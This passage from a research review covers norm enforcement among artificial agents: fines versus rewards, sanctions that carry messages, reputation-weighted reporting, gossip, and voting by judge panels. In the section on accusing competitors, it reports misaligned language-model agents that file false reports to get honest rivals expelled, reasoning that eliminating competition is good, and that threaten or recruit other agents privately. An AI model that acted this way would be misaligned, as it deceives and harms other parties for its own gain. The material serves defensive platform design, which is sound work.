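Language-model agents have less to gain from practice because they can often punish with a single command, such as filing a report. They struggle instead to work out the rule, and practice on some norms may not help much with others. When Li and colleagues trained a small model on some of their norms and tested it on similar ones, its success rate rose from zero to only 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from watching others. Extra rules would also give newcomers, like those in Wynn and colleagues' study, more to copy.

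A designer can show newcomers that a group enforces its norms by publishing how often violations led to sanctions. Pointless rules could also show this, but less efficiently. If violations of an important rule are too rare to give a reliable figure, the designer can stage some. Neither method assumes that agents who enforce silly rules also enforce important ones.

The designer needs to be sure that a rule is pointless before removing it. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the berry study, mentions groups in Latin America that add ash to the pot when they cook maize. The cooks generally explain this as tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. Suspending a rule for a week would not reveal a benefit that takes months to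 appear.

A designer who knows what a rule is for can tell the agents. The large gain in *NormGym* came from stating the norms, which had no purpose to explain, so the experiment can't show whether explaining a norm's purpose would help further. There are two reasons to expect it would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that can't follow every rule should give up the silly ones first, but one that considers all rules equally important will cut corners on all of them equally. An agent that knows a rule's purpose can also recognise when the rule no longer applies. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a sign that still reserves a road for emergency vehicles after the emergency is over.

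However, agents may disagree about what a rule's purpose requires. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the same tension in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, where rules are more predictable but judgement works better in new situations. When agents rely on judgement to enforce norms, one may punish what another excuses. An agent that profits from a violation also has a motive to conclude that the rule's purpose permits it. A designer could limit both problems by letting agents cite the purpose to request an exception, while sanctions still follow the written rule until someone grants the exception.

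Researchers could test this by telling some groups only the rule and others both the rule and its purpose. The test should include cases where obeying the rule defeats its purpose, and cases where it doesn't but an agent would profit from claiming that it does.

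## How large a sanction should be, and what form it should take

An agent that knows a rule and sees another agent break it still has to decide how hard to punish. The payoffs of the game set a minimum. In the four-player public goods game, a free rider gains 12 tokens by keeping everything while the others contribute everything. If each punishment point costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target, as in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, four points cancel the gain. An agent that cares only about its own tokens is then indifferent between contributing and free riding, so a real system would add a small margin. At four points, the target loses 12 tokens and the punishers spend 4, which makes the group 16 tokens poorer.

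Each round that the former free rider contributes, the group earns 12 tokens more than it otherwise would, so it recovers the 16 tokens lost to the punishment in the second round. If the free rider retaliates with four points of its own, the loss doubles to 32 tokens and the group doesn't break even until the third round.

| What happens | Tokens destroyed | Round in which the group breaks even |
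|---|---|---|
| Agents believe the threat and nobody free rides | 0 | – |
| The contributors assign four points between them | 16 | Second |
| The free rider retaliates with four points | 32 | Third |
| Each of the three contributors assigns four points | 48 | Fourth |
| The contributors assign two points between them and the agent keeps free riding | 8 in every round | Never |

A fine that is too small can be worse than no fine. A free rider who loses six tokens to two punishment points is still six tokens ahead and keeps free riding, while the group loses another eight tokens each time. A fine larger than needed to deter free riding wastes the excess. Contributors who decide separately can easily make either mistake, because none of them knows what the others will assign.

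The fine also has to be larger if violations often go unnoticed. If enforcers catch only half of them, each fine has to take 24 tokens to cancel an expected gain of 12. The average loss per violation stays at 16 tokens, but a mistaken fine destroys 32 tokens instead of 16, without restoring any contribution.

If agents believe a threat of punishment, it doesn't have to be carried out. People often have to punish someone before others take their threats seriously, but an operator can make its threats credible in advance by publishing its enforcement code and having the platform impose fines automatically. This works for agents that can read the rule, but a reinforcement learner has to incur the fine during training before it can respond to the threat.

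The time to break even depends heavily on how much cooperation is worth. If each token in the pot returned 0.3 tokens to each player instead of 0.4, a free rider would gain 14 tokens and a restored contribution would add only 4 to the group's total. The necessary fine would destroy almost 19 tokens, so the group would not break even until the fifth round. With a return of 0.7, the fine would destroy 8 tokens and the first restored contribution would add 36, which more than covers the loss.

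Experiments with people show a similar spread. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions and 7,100 people. In the first set of experiments, the option to punish raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everyone contributes everything. In a second set, which repeated each condition several times, efficiency fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. In that set, punishment cut efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst case and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best. The best predictor of punishment's effect was whether players could talk to each other.

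### When more cooperation means less welfare

*Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) models this conflict. Each of fifty players plays a prisoner's dilemma with every other. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. At each step, one player compares its payoff with another's and is more likely to copy that player's strategy if that player earns more. Occasionally it switches strategy at random instead.

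The state of the population, *s*, is the number of players using each strategy. If *p*(*s*) is the share of time the population spends in state *s* in the long run, then

social welfare = sum over all *s* of *p*(*s*) × (total payoff in *s* − institution's spending in *s*).

The level of cooperation is the average share of cooperators, weighted the same way. It does not account for the resources anyone used to bring about the cooperation.

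In the version with peer enforcement, some cooperators spend 1 unit of their own payoff to lower a defector's payoff or raise a cooperator's. Punishment usually produced more cooperation, but reward produced more welfare in most cases. Punishers spend nothing when everyone around them cooperates, while rewarders keep spending and fall behind cooperators who give no rewards. But each reward benefits its recipient. As Han and colleagues increased the effect of each unit spent, welfare generally rose under reward and usually fell under punishment.

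They also modelled an institution that does the rewarding or fining. A reward for cooperating and an equal fine for defecting change a player's incentives by the same amount, so they led to the same level of cooperation. Rewards left the population better off than universal defection over a much wider range of settings than fines did. Fines did so only if each unit the institution spent took more than two from the defector. When each unit took three, welfare peaked at a fine of about 1.6 units, where about 80% of players cooperated. Welfare can peak like this only if some players keep defecting despite the fine, because a fine that nobody incurs doesn't reduce welfare.

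Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, derived formulas that make the difference easy to see. Suppose *i* of *N* agents contribute, each contribution adds *g* to the group's total, and the institution spends *s* on each agent it rewards or fines. Each token it spends changes the target's payoff by *a* tokens. Compared with a population in which nobody contributes and the institution does nothing, welfare is

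- with rewards: *i* × *g* − *i* × (1 − *a*) × *s*
- with fines: *i* × *g* − (*N* − *i*) × (1 + *a*) × *s*

A reward moves tokens to the contributor, so only the overhead is lost. With a fine, both the tokens the institution spends and the tokens it takes from the target are lost. However, an institution that uses rewards has to reward every contributor, while one that uses fines has to fine only the free riders.

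The table applies the formulas to 100 agents who play in groups of four with the payoffs used above, so *g* is 12. The fine takes 12 tokens and costs the institution 4. The reward is also 12 tokens, but the institution spends 15 to deliver it.

| Agents contributing | Welfare without enforcement | Welfare with fines | Welfare with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 720 | 80 | 540 |
| 80 | 960 | 640 | 720 |
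| 90 | 1,080 | 920 | 810 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 900 |

If 60 agents would contribute anyway and fines raise that number to 80, cooperation rises by a third but welfare falls from 720 to 640. The fines improve welfare only if at least 83 agents contribute. Rewards produce higher welfare than fines when 84 or fewer agents contribute. Above 84, fines do better because few agents are left to fine, while the overhead on rewards keeps growing.

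Nguyen and colleagues proved that the incentive that maximizes welfare is either zero or close to the amount that exactly cancels the advantage of free riding. When it isn't zero, it gets closer to that amount the more reliably agents copy higher earners. For the payoffs in the table, that amount is 12.24 tokens, and it approaches the 12 tokens given by the simple calculation as the population grows.

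They also found the exact condition under which reward does at least as well as punishment. If both are equally efficient, *a* must be at least

(*N* − 2) / (*N* + 2(*N* − 1)*H*), where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*N* − 1).

For 100 agents this is about 0.09, so reward would still outperform punishment even if the institution delivered only nine tokens for every hundred it spent. In the numerical examples, the best level of punishment was usually zero, and getting a positive level required setting the benefit of cooperating at 25 times its cost.

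These results favour reward too strongly for a system that can reach full compliance. Nguyen and colleagues add up welfare only over states in which some agents cooperate and others defect. They leave out the time after everyone cooperates, when fines cost nothing but an inefficient reward still costs something every round. A designer who expects nearly everyone to comply should prefer a credible fine. Reward is safer if many agents will keep breaking the rule, provided the institution can deliver it cheaply.

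In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, the same group (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) let peer punishers and peer rewarders compete in one population of 10,000 agents on a grid. Punishers again did more for cooperation and rewarders more for welfare. Institutional subsidies for ordinary cooperators achieved almost nothing. Subsidising the punishers and rewarders helped, at least when each unit they spent had a large effect, while fining the punishers nearly eliminated cooperation. The punishers in this model never make mistakes, so the results don't show what happens when enforcers target the innocent.

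### Punishment that states the norm

If every fine destroys value, a designer can reduce the loss by getting more compliance from each one, for example by attaching a message. *A cognitive model of punishment* (Giardini, Andrighetto and Conte, 2010) distinguishes three responses to a violation according to the enforcer's goal. An avenger wants the offender to suffer and onlookers to see that the avenger does not accept insults. A punisher wants to deter the offender from doing it again. A sanctioner also wants the offender to understand that a norm exists, that the offender broke it, and that it deserves respect even when nobody would punish a violation. Andrighetto and Villatoro use "sanction" in this narrower sense of punishment with a message.

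*Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance* (Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2011) tested the idea with simulated agents that play a prisoner's dilemma and can then punish defectors. An agent recognises a norm after it has received at least two messages stating the norm and has observed ten acts that follow or defend it. From then on, its choices depend on both its own payoffs and the norm's "salience", a number between 0 and 1 that tracks how seriously the group seems to take the norm. Agents that have recognised the norm add a message when they punish.

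Defecting against a cooperator earned 5 points and cooperating with one earned 3, so a penalty of 3 was enough to make defection the worse choice. The agents reached high cooperation at this penalty when punishment carried the message, but needed a harsher penalty when it didn't. The message also helped cooperation survive when the researchers added free riders to an established population. Cooperation withstood 200 newcomers with the message, but collapsed after 100 without it.

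The researchers built part of this advantage into the agents. A punishment with a message adds three times as much to a norm's salience as one without (weights of 0.99 and 0.33), and salience directly makes agents more cooperative. They adjusted the weights using experiments with people, so the simulation's results may apply to people. The results do not show that an agent without such a module would respond to a message at all.

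*Distributed Punishment as a Norm-Signalling Tool* (Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2012) provides indirect evidence from people. Each participant played a public goods game with three computer players, without being told that they were programs. After ten rounds, none, one, two or all three of them punished the participant. Punishment always reduced the participant's payoff to zero, however many players took part. Participants still cooperated more when all three punished than when one or two did.

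The researchers suggest that people see punishment by one player as self-interest and punishment by three as the defence of a norm. But a participant punished by three players may also expect at least one of them to notice next time, which would deter a purely selfish person too. Agents with the norm module behaved much like the participants, though the number of punishers affected them less. When three players punished, reinforcement learners without the module cooperated only slightly less than either group, so most of the effect may not require any understanding of norms.

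A message can inform language-model agents as well as add emphasis, because they often fail to work out what the rule is. In *NormGym*, most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures disappeared once Li and colleagues told it the norm. They stated the norm in advance rather than with a penalty, but an agent that has just incurred an unexplained penalty lacks the same information.

### Fines that adjust

Another way to save is to adjust the fine as conditions change. Villatoro and colleagues' agents could raise the penalty by 0.1 whenever the number of defectors was above a tolerated level and had not fallen since the previous step. Otherwise they lowered it by 0.1. The table shows averages per time step.

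| | Punishments | Size of each penalty | Total penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, no message | 4.87 | 5.00 | 24.4 |
| Adjusting penalty, no message | 2.11 | 5.16 | 10.9 |
| Fixed penalty, with message | 1.59 | 5.00 | 7.9 |
| Adjusting penalty, with message | 1.16 | 3.70 | 4.3 |

Adjusting the penalty cut total penalties by 55% without a message and by 46% with one. But without a message, the average penalty did not fall. Once most agents cooperated, the penalty dropped until agents again gained more by defecting. Defection then increased, and the penalty had to rise. With a message, agents kept cooperating out of regard for the norm while the penalty was low, so the penalty could stay lower.

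*Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) proposes what looks like the opposite rule. Its agents sit on a grid and play in overlapping groups of five. Some fine every defector the same amount. Others double both the fine and what they spend on it, but only in groups where at least half the members cooperate. The paper compares this with a reversed rule, under which the second type doubles the fine where cooperators are in the minority.

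Doubling the fine in cooperative groups stopped defectors from dominating once the basic fine reached about 0.46 of a contribution. Doubling it in uncooperative groups instead required a basic fine of about 0.54. The difference arises at the borders between cooperative and uncooperative areas, where a heavy fine can convert a defector whose neighbours mostly cooperate. The convert then helps neighbouring groups reach the threshold for heavier fines. In an area full of defectors, a punisher spends a lot on punishment but converts few of them, so its payoff falls behind and its neighbours stop copying it.

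The 15% gap between these figures is the difference between the two doubling rules, although the paper's abstract describes it as an advantage over uniform punishment. Lee and colleagues did not test a population in which all punishers used the same fine. Such punishers did nearly all of the enforcing under the reversed rule, though, so 0.54 may be close to their threshold. The lower figure also refers to the fine before doubling, so it does not show that agents paid less in fines overall.

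The two designs lead to different recommendations because their enforcers face different constraints. Villatoro and colleagues' agents ignore how much punishing reduces their own payoff when they decide whether to punish again, so they can respond to a wave of defection with higher fines. Lee and colleagues' punishers disappear if they earn too little. A platform that pays for enforcement from its own budget can therefore raise fines when violations spread, but agents that pay for enforcement themselves should concentrate it where most others already comply.

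### Warnings and hints

Enforcers can also respond without taking anything from the target. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) simulates a pandemic with 100 reinforcement learners, 30 of them infected at the start. The agents want to shop, hike, rest or get vaccinated, and the norm is that infected agents stay out of public places. A healthy agent that meets a visibly ill one in a café can force it into quarantine, warn it that it will be quarantined if it stays, or hint at disapproval by acting coldly.

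The researchers compared societies that used different combinations of these responses, and balanced the societies so that agents in each received about the same amount of information. Agents that received hints as well as the threat of quarantine settled on a norm faster than the others, incurred fewer penalties and achieved more of their goals. Where few agents were vaccinated, they learned to isolate themselves, a short-term loss that spared them a longer quarantine.

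As with salience, the designers set the weight of soft responses in advance. An agent gives a warning half the weight of a real sanction and a hint 30%, always understands what the sender meant, and never receives a dishonest message. The societies with warnings and hints also kept forced quarantine, so the experiment supports adding soft responses to a penalty, not replacing it. An earlier simulation of agents in a queue, *Noe* (2021), likewise found that a norm took hold faster when agents responded to emotions as well as sanctions. But those agents also considered the possible consequences of their actions, so emotions may not explain the whole difference.

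Hints may have another advantage in the pandemic simulation, which Tzeng and colleagues did not measure separately. Agents judge each other's health by appearance, and a healthy agent looks ill 20% of the time. An unjustified hint harms that agent much less than an unjustified quarantine.

### Enforcers that learn by trial and error

In most of these models, the designer decides when agents punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, let reinforcement learners learn when to punish. Five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. An agent could punish its own partner under direct punishment, while only agents outside the pair could punish under third-party punishment. In some versions, agents chose their partners by reputation, which improved when they cooperated or punished a defector and worsened when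 they defected or punished a cooperator.

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested two bonuses for punishing a defector. Before any bonus, punishing took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target. With a bonus of 7, the punisher still lost 3 points overall, and agents never learned to punish or to cooperate, even when a good reputation could attract partners. With a bonus of 12, the punisher gained 2 points overall, and cooperation emerged in every version.

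Populations that used both kinds of punishment cooperated most and reached that level fastest, but always earned the least. Populations that used only direct punishment cooperated somewhat less and ended up with the highest total reward, especially if agents could choose their partners.

The difference came from how much practice the agents got in telling cooperators from defectors. Under direct punishment, they began by punishing both alike, and defection stayed common for about 350 of the 2,000 episodes. With that much practice, they almost entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Under third-party punishment, cooperation spread so early that agents met few defectors, and some never learned to leave cooperators alone. Allowing both kinds of punishment doubled the opportunities for this mistake.

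A designer could avoid the trade-off by training enforcers against scripted defectors before they join the population, though Dasgupta and Musolesi did not try this. In their simulation, the bonus comes from outside the population, but a real platform would have to pay it. The system would then lose 13 points per punishment, 10 from the punisher and 3 from the target, whether or not the punishment was justified. Counting the bonus would probably widen direct punishment's lead at the end of training, because populations using it punished least by then.

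### Which human habits are worth copying

The strongest case is for explaining a punishment, at least to agents that can use the explanation. Sending a message takes almost no resources, and language-model agents follow a norm far more reliably once someone has told them what it is. A reinforcement learner can use the message only if the designer includes it in the agent's observations and it helps predict the agent's reward.

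People often start with a mild penalty and increase it if the offence continues. The simulations instead support adjusting fines to the number of violations in the population. A small first fine makes sense if the offender may not have known the rule, but a message can deal with ignorance more cheaply. If the agent knowingly broke the rule for profit, a fine smaller than its gain destroys tokens without deterring it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' file-sharing network, penalties that grew with each remembered offence stayed too small to deter anyone until agents pooled their records. For artificial agents, it would be better to state the norm in a warning, then impose a fine large enough to cancel the gain. Nobody has compared this sequence with gradual escalation.

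Forgiveness avoids waste if it means that enforcers stop punishing an agent once it complies. In the four-player game, each further round of punishment would destroy 16 tokens without restoring another contribution. Lowering the fine is riskier. Villatoro and colleagues' agents did so whenever cooperation was high, and those that punished without sending a message soon faced another surge in defection. An operator can therefore stop punishing an agent that complies but keep the fine for the next offence unchanged.

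Other human habits only cause losses in these models. Retaliation doubles the loss from a fine and deters others from enforcing the norm. People also punish near the end of a game, but when fewer than two rounds remain, punishment cannot make up for the losses it causes unless other agents will hear of it and behave better elsewhere. When three angry contributors each impose a full penalty, they destroy three times as much as one penalty would and deter the free rider no better. Artificial agents can avoid this by checking whether someone else has already punished the free rider before they do so themselves.

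## Establishing that a rule was broken

An agent that has chosen the right penalty can still impose it on the wrong target. In most of the experiments above, a computer displayed what everyone had contributed or marked the agents that ate a forbidden berry, so the facts were never in doubt. On a real platform, someone has to notice and report a violation, and someone has to decide whether the report is true.

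### Accusing a competitor

Ye and Steinhardt let language-model agents supply the evidence against their competitors. In one of their three simulated environments, marketing agents write posts and each of 64 simulated users votes for a favourite. In another, pairs of chatbots answer the same request and a panel of users picks the better answer. In the third, fishing firms share a lake whose fish stock regrows unless they catch too much. Every agent receives the norms in its prompt and may report any other agent. An agent that the platform removes earns nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

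Half of the agents were misaligned. In one version, they ran on a language model trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. Three other versions used prompts instead, ranging from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit suggestion to report rivals and get them removed.

Under the simplest rule, the platform removes every agent that anyone reports. In two of the three environments, marketing and chatbot, this expelled compliant agents nearly as fast as violators. The specially trained agents there filed false reports, although nobody had trained them to. One noted in its reasoning that a target sold a competing product and that "it's always good to eliminate competition". In the fishery, agents with the same training filed mostly accurate reports, and the rule worked better.

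Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to what agents gain from a report. A marketer can gain votes when any rival is removed, honest or not, but a fishing firm gains most when a firm that overfishes is removed, and that firm is also the most likely to be breaking the norms. This explanation is plausible but not certain. Accurate reports were also easier to write in the fishery, because firms could see what every other firm had caught, whereas marketers saw only the most popular posts. And the rate of false reports stayed about the same when the researchers raised the number of marketers or chatbots from 16 to 64, though one might expect it to rise with fiercer competition if agents were weighing the advantage carefully.

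The chatbots' instructions may also have encouraged abuse, because one sentence prompted every agent to consider both its place on the leaderboard and whether to report its last opponent. But the marketers had no leaderboard, and the misaligned ones still filed false reports.

Agents that were merely told to win at all costs filed false reports in the fishery too, at far higher rates than the specially trained agents, and most of the firms were gone within three rounds. A few of the specially trained agents also used private messages to threaten rivals or to recruit others to report a third agent. Several reports against the same agent may therefore all come from one agent's plan.

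### Making false reports costly

One remedy is to check each report before acting on it. Under Ye and Steinhardt's Checked rule, a very small language model, the verifier, compares the accused agent's recent actions with the norms. The platform removes the agent only if the verifier finds a clear violation. But every report then requires a check, and an agent whose false report is rejected can file another in the next round without penalty.

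The Backfire rule removes the reporter whenever the verifier rejects the report. This deters liars, but it also expels honest agents whose reports are mistaken or wrongly rejected.

The other two rules give each agent a reputation as a reporter. A report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the verifier examines the accused only once that score reaches a threshold. If the verifier rejects the report, the reporter stays on the platform but its later reports count for less. An agent with *v* accurate and *f* false reports has the reputation

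(α + *v*) / (α + β + *v* + penalty).

Ye and Steinhardt set α to 2 and β to 1, which treats a newcomer as if it had already filed two accurate reports and one false one. Its reputation is therefore 2/3. They set the threshold at 2/3 too, so a single report from a newcomer triggers a check. The penalty for false reports can take three forms:

- equal weighting: *f*
- heavier weighting: *k* × *f*
- escalating: *k* × (1 + 2 + … + *f*), which equals *k* × *f*(*f* + 1)/2

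With *k* set to 3, an agent that has filed two false reports and no accurate ones has a penalty of 2 under equal weighting, 6 under heavier weighting and 9 under escalating penalties. To get back to 2/3, it needs 4 accurate reports under equal weighting, since (2 + 4)/(3 + 4 + 2) = 6/9. It needs 12 under heavier weighting (14/21) and 18 under escalating penalties (20/30).

| | Equal weighting | Heavier weighting | Escalating |
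|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation after two false reports | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Accurate reports needed to recover from one false report | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| … from two | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| … from ten | 20 | 60 | 330 |
| Most false reports an agent can fit into 300 without dropping below 2/3 | 100 | 42 | 9 |

The last row shows why the form of the penalty matters. Under equal weighting, an agent can keep a newcomer's standing forever by filing two accurate reports for each false one. Heavier weighting raises the number of accurate reports needed, but the strategy still works. Under escalating penalties, no fixed ratio works, because the number of accurate reports needed to offset each false one keeps rising.

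Ye and Steinhardt tested equal weighting (RepVote) and escalating penalties (EscRepVote) in simulation, and analysed heavier weighting only in theory. To score a rule, they measured the share of violators it had removed by the time it had removed a given share of compliant agents, and compared this with random removal. A score of 1 is no better than random removal, and higher is better. The table shows four of the twelve combinations of environment and misaligned agent, and each rule's worst score across all twelve.

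| Rule | Marketing, trained agents | Chatbots, trained agents | Fishery, trained agents | Chatbots told to abuse reports | Worst of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 | 1.77 |

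EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and a close third in the other. Backfire did best in five settings, all with agents whose prompts hinted at abuse. These agents file so many false reports that expelling false reporters mostly removes rule-breakers. But Backfire also produced the worst result, 0.72, because among the specially trained chatbots it removed compliant agents faster than random expulsion would have. Escalating penalties are therefore the better choice for an operator who doesn't know what kind of agents will join.

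Small differences between the scores mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt raised *k* from 1 to 7 in one chatbot setting, the score went from 4.43 to 3.13 to 6.61 to 3.64, a pattern they attribute to chance.

Escalation also punishes honest mistakes, because the formula treats them the same as lies. The reputation of any agent that keeps making mistakes eventually falls towards zero, though 15 rounds are too short to show this. If the verifier rejects one in twenty of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reputation after 100 reports is 0.68, still slightly above a newcomer's. It falls to 0.54 after 200 reports and 0.20 after 1,000, which is lower than the reputation of a newcomer that has lied once. The most active honest reporters would lose their influence first. A long-running platform could stop counting old rejections, but that would also benefit a patient liar.

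None of these rules helps with violations that nobody reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest requiring each agent to review a randomly chosen agent from time to time, or giving a small bonus for accurate reports, but they tested neither.

### Gossip as evidence

Agents can warn each other even without a platform to collect reports. In experiments from *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents played a game in which a donor can give up something to provide a larger benefit to a recipient. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can't return the favour or retaliate. It can only tell everyone how the donor behaved, in a message with one of five graded tones. Later partners can then refuse to help a donor with a bad record and keep what they would have given up.

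In a game with no fixed end and no gossip, six of the eight language models never donated, and the other two did so in 8% and 36% of rounds. With gossip, the rates ranged from 60% to 100%. When the agents instead knew how many rounds there would be, those running on reasoning models mostly refused to donate even with gossip. Refusing is the self-interested choice, since a good reputation has no value after the last round.

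Gossip also worked when some agents lied. Zhu and colleagues added two attackers that never donated, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers because they compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped helping agents that repeatedly gave nothing. However, an ordinary recipient in this game has little to gain from slandering a donor it will never meet again. Ye and Steinhardt's marketers could win votes by slandering a rival, so gossip among direct competitors would probably be much less honest.

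The content of the messages also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which number was good. Even with that information, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages. A sentence can include what the donor did and why the recipient disapproves, which gives listeners something to check.

Designers must separately choose how far gossip travels. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) studied reinforcement learners that form opinions of the agents they see and average them with the opinions of all agents within a set distance. A distance of zero keeps opinions private, and an unlimited distance shares them with everyone. In an apple-picking game where apples stop regrowing if agents strip an area bare, sharing opinions led to higher rewards and more peaceful behaviour. Agents in earlier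 versions of this game had preserved the apples mainly by removing each other from play.

Averaging can mislead as evidence because, as Wu and Silva acknowledge, a group can agree on a wrong assessment. Suppose one of five neighbouring agents misreads an innocent act and forms an opinion of −0.5, while the other four saw nothing and hold an opinion of 0. After they average, all five have an opinion of −0.1. An outsider who polled them would find five agents in agreement, though only one saw anything. Agents that pass on gossip should therefore also say who witnessed the act, so that listeners can count witnesses instead of opinions.

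*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) compares contributions by people and by language-model agents in a game with gossip and in one where groups could also exclude a member. People's average contribution rose from 29.8 to 42.9 with the threat of exclusion. The corresponding change in five versions of the agents ranged from a fall of 2.1 to a rise of 5.4. Simulations of people may therefore understate how strongly people react to the threat of exclusion, even when the agents can gossip.

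### Asking several judges

Since a single verifier can be wrong, a platform might ask several and follow the majority. Condorcet made the case for majority judgment in the eighteenth century. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three judges is right 90% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 98% of the time.

Language-model judges tend to make the same errors, however. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested how well panels of nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another. On one dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On another, the best member beat the panel. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy closed little of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

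A majority vote can also discard a problem that only one judge found. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), panels of models looked for faulty steps in written reasoning, and a majority vote found only 38 to 63% of them. Letting the judges discuss their findings recovered many of the missed steps but took more computation. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that could answer that the evidence was conflicting. In almost half of the cases where a panel wrongly took a side, one judge had given that answer and the others had outvoted it. When the panel could take a side only if no judge reported a conflict, it recognised 89% of the conflicting cases but was right on only 67% of the clear ones, compared with 78% for judges that answered directly.

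### Majorities that contradict themselves

A panel can reach contradictory verdicts even when every judge reasons perfectly. Suppose a platform requires agents to label paid posts, and three judges consider a complaint about a missing label. An agent has broken the rule only if the rule applied to the post and the label was missing.

| | Did the rule apply? | Did the act occur? | Was there a violation? |
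|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, yet the majority finds that the rule applied, that the label was missing, and that there was no violation. Legal scholars discovered this problem in courts with several judges, and List and Pettit (2002) call the general version the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating sets of judgments*. If each of three judges independently has an 80% chance of answering yes to each question, the dilemma arises in about one case in ten.

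Replacing majority voting with another voting rule does not solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no method of combining judgments can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of judgments, as long as each judge is consistent. (*universal domain*)
- It gives every judge the same weight. (*anonymity*)
- It treats every proposition alike, so that the group's answer to each depends only on the judges' answers to that one. (*systematicity*)
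- The group's judgments are complete, consistent and include whatever follows from them.

The table shows the core of the proof. Exactly two judges accept each of three statements: that the rule applied, that the act occurred, and that there was no violation. A method that gives judges equal weight and treats statements alike can only count supporters, so it must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group rejects all three, it must accept that there was a violation, but a violation implies that the rule applied, which the group has rejected. The full proof extends this to any group of two or more judges.

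A panel therefore has to give up one of the conditions, and each choice has a price.

A panel of judges can give up universal domain by talking until their views are compatible. Majority voting gives consistent answers if the judges can be ordered so that, on every question, those who answer yes are all at one end and those who answer no are all at the other. The majority then always agrees with the judge in the middle, whose views are consistent. But discussion takes time, may never produce such an order, and can spread one judge's error to the rest.

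Giving up anonymity means letting one judge decide, perhaps only when the majority's judgments contradict each other. That judge's mistakes can then make the verdict wrong, and anyone who wants to corrupt the verdict needs to deceive only one judge.

The panel can give up systematicity by voting on whether the rule applied and whether the act occurred, then deriving the verdict from the answers. In the example, it would find a violation even though two of the three judges believe there was none. The judges also have to agree on which questions come first.

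Finally, the panel can leave some questions open. It can accept only statements with very broad support. With three linked questions, contradictions are impossible if each statement needs more than two thirds of the votes, which on a panel of three means all of them. Many cases then end without a verdict. The panel can instead vote only on whether there was a violation. This also avoids contradictions, but the panel can't tell the accused which question decided the case, so other agents learn less about what the rule requires.

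List and Pettit also mention accepting the contradiction or refusing to draw conclusions from it, but a platform cannot act on either.

To compare these drawbacks, suppose that three judges err independently and that each has an 80% chance of answering any given question correctly. The innocent agent in the table was subject to the rule but did not commit the act.

| Method | Chance of convicting a violator | Chance of convicting the innocent agent |
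|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 64% | 16% |
| Majority vote on the verdict only | 70% | 7% |
| Majority vote on each question, verdict derived | 80% | 9% |
| Unanimity required | 26% | 0.4% |

Voting on each question catches more violators and produces reasons, which suits a platform that punishes violators with a warning. Voting only on the verdict convicts fewer innocent agents and may be better if the platform expels violators. Because language-model judges make many of the same errors, a real panel's results would be closer to a single judge's.

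The calculation assumes that the judges are honest, but voting on each question gives them a reason to lie. In the example, judge B believes there was no violation, but the panel finds one. If B falsely answers that the rule did not apply, the majority on that question switches to no and the panel acquits. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, proved that when judgments constrain each other as they do here, any method will sometimes reward a judge for lying if it accepts all consistent inputs, always gives consistent results, weighs judges equally and favours neither side in a two-way split. This matters most if the judges compete with the accused.

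On a single numerical question, such as how much damage a violation did, a panel can avoid the problem by using the median estimate. If three judges estimate the loss at 10, 12 and 14 tokens, the average and the median are both 12. The judge who estimated 14 can raise the average to 14 by claiming 20, but the median stays at 12.

### Conflicting norms and justified violations

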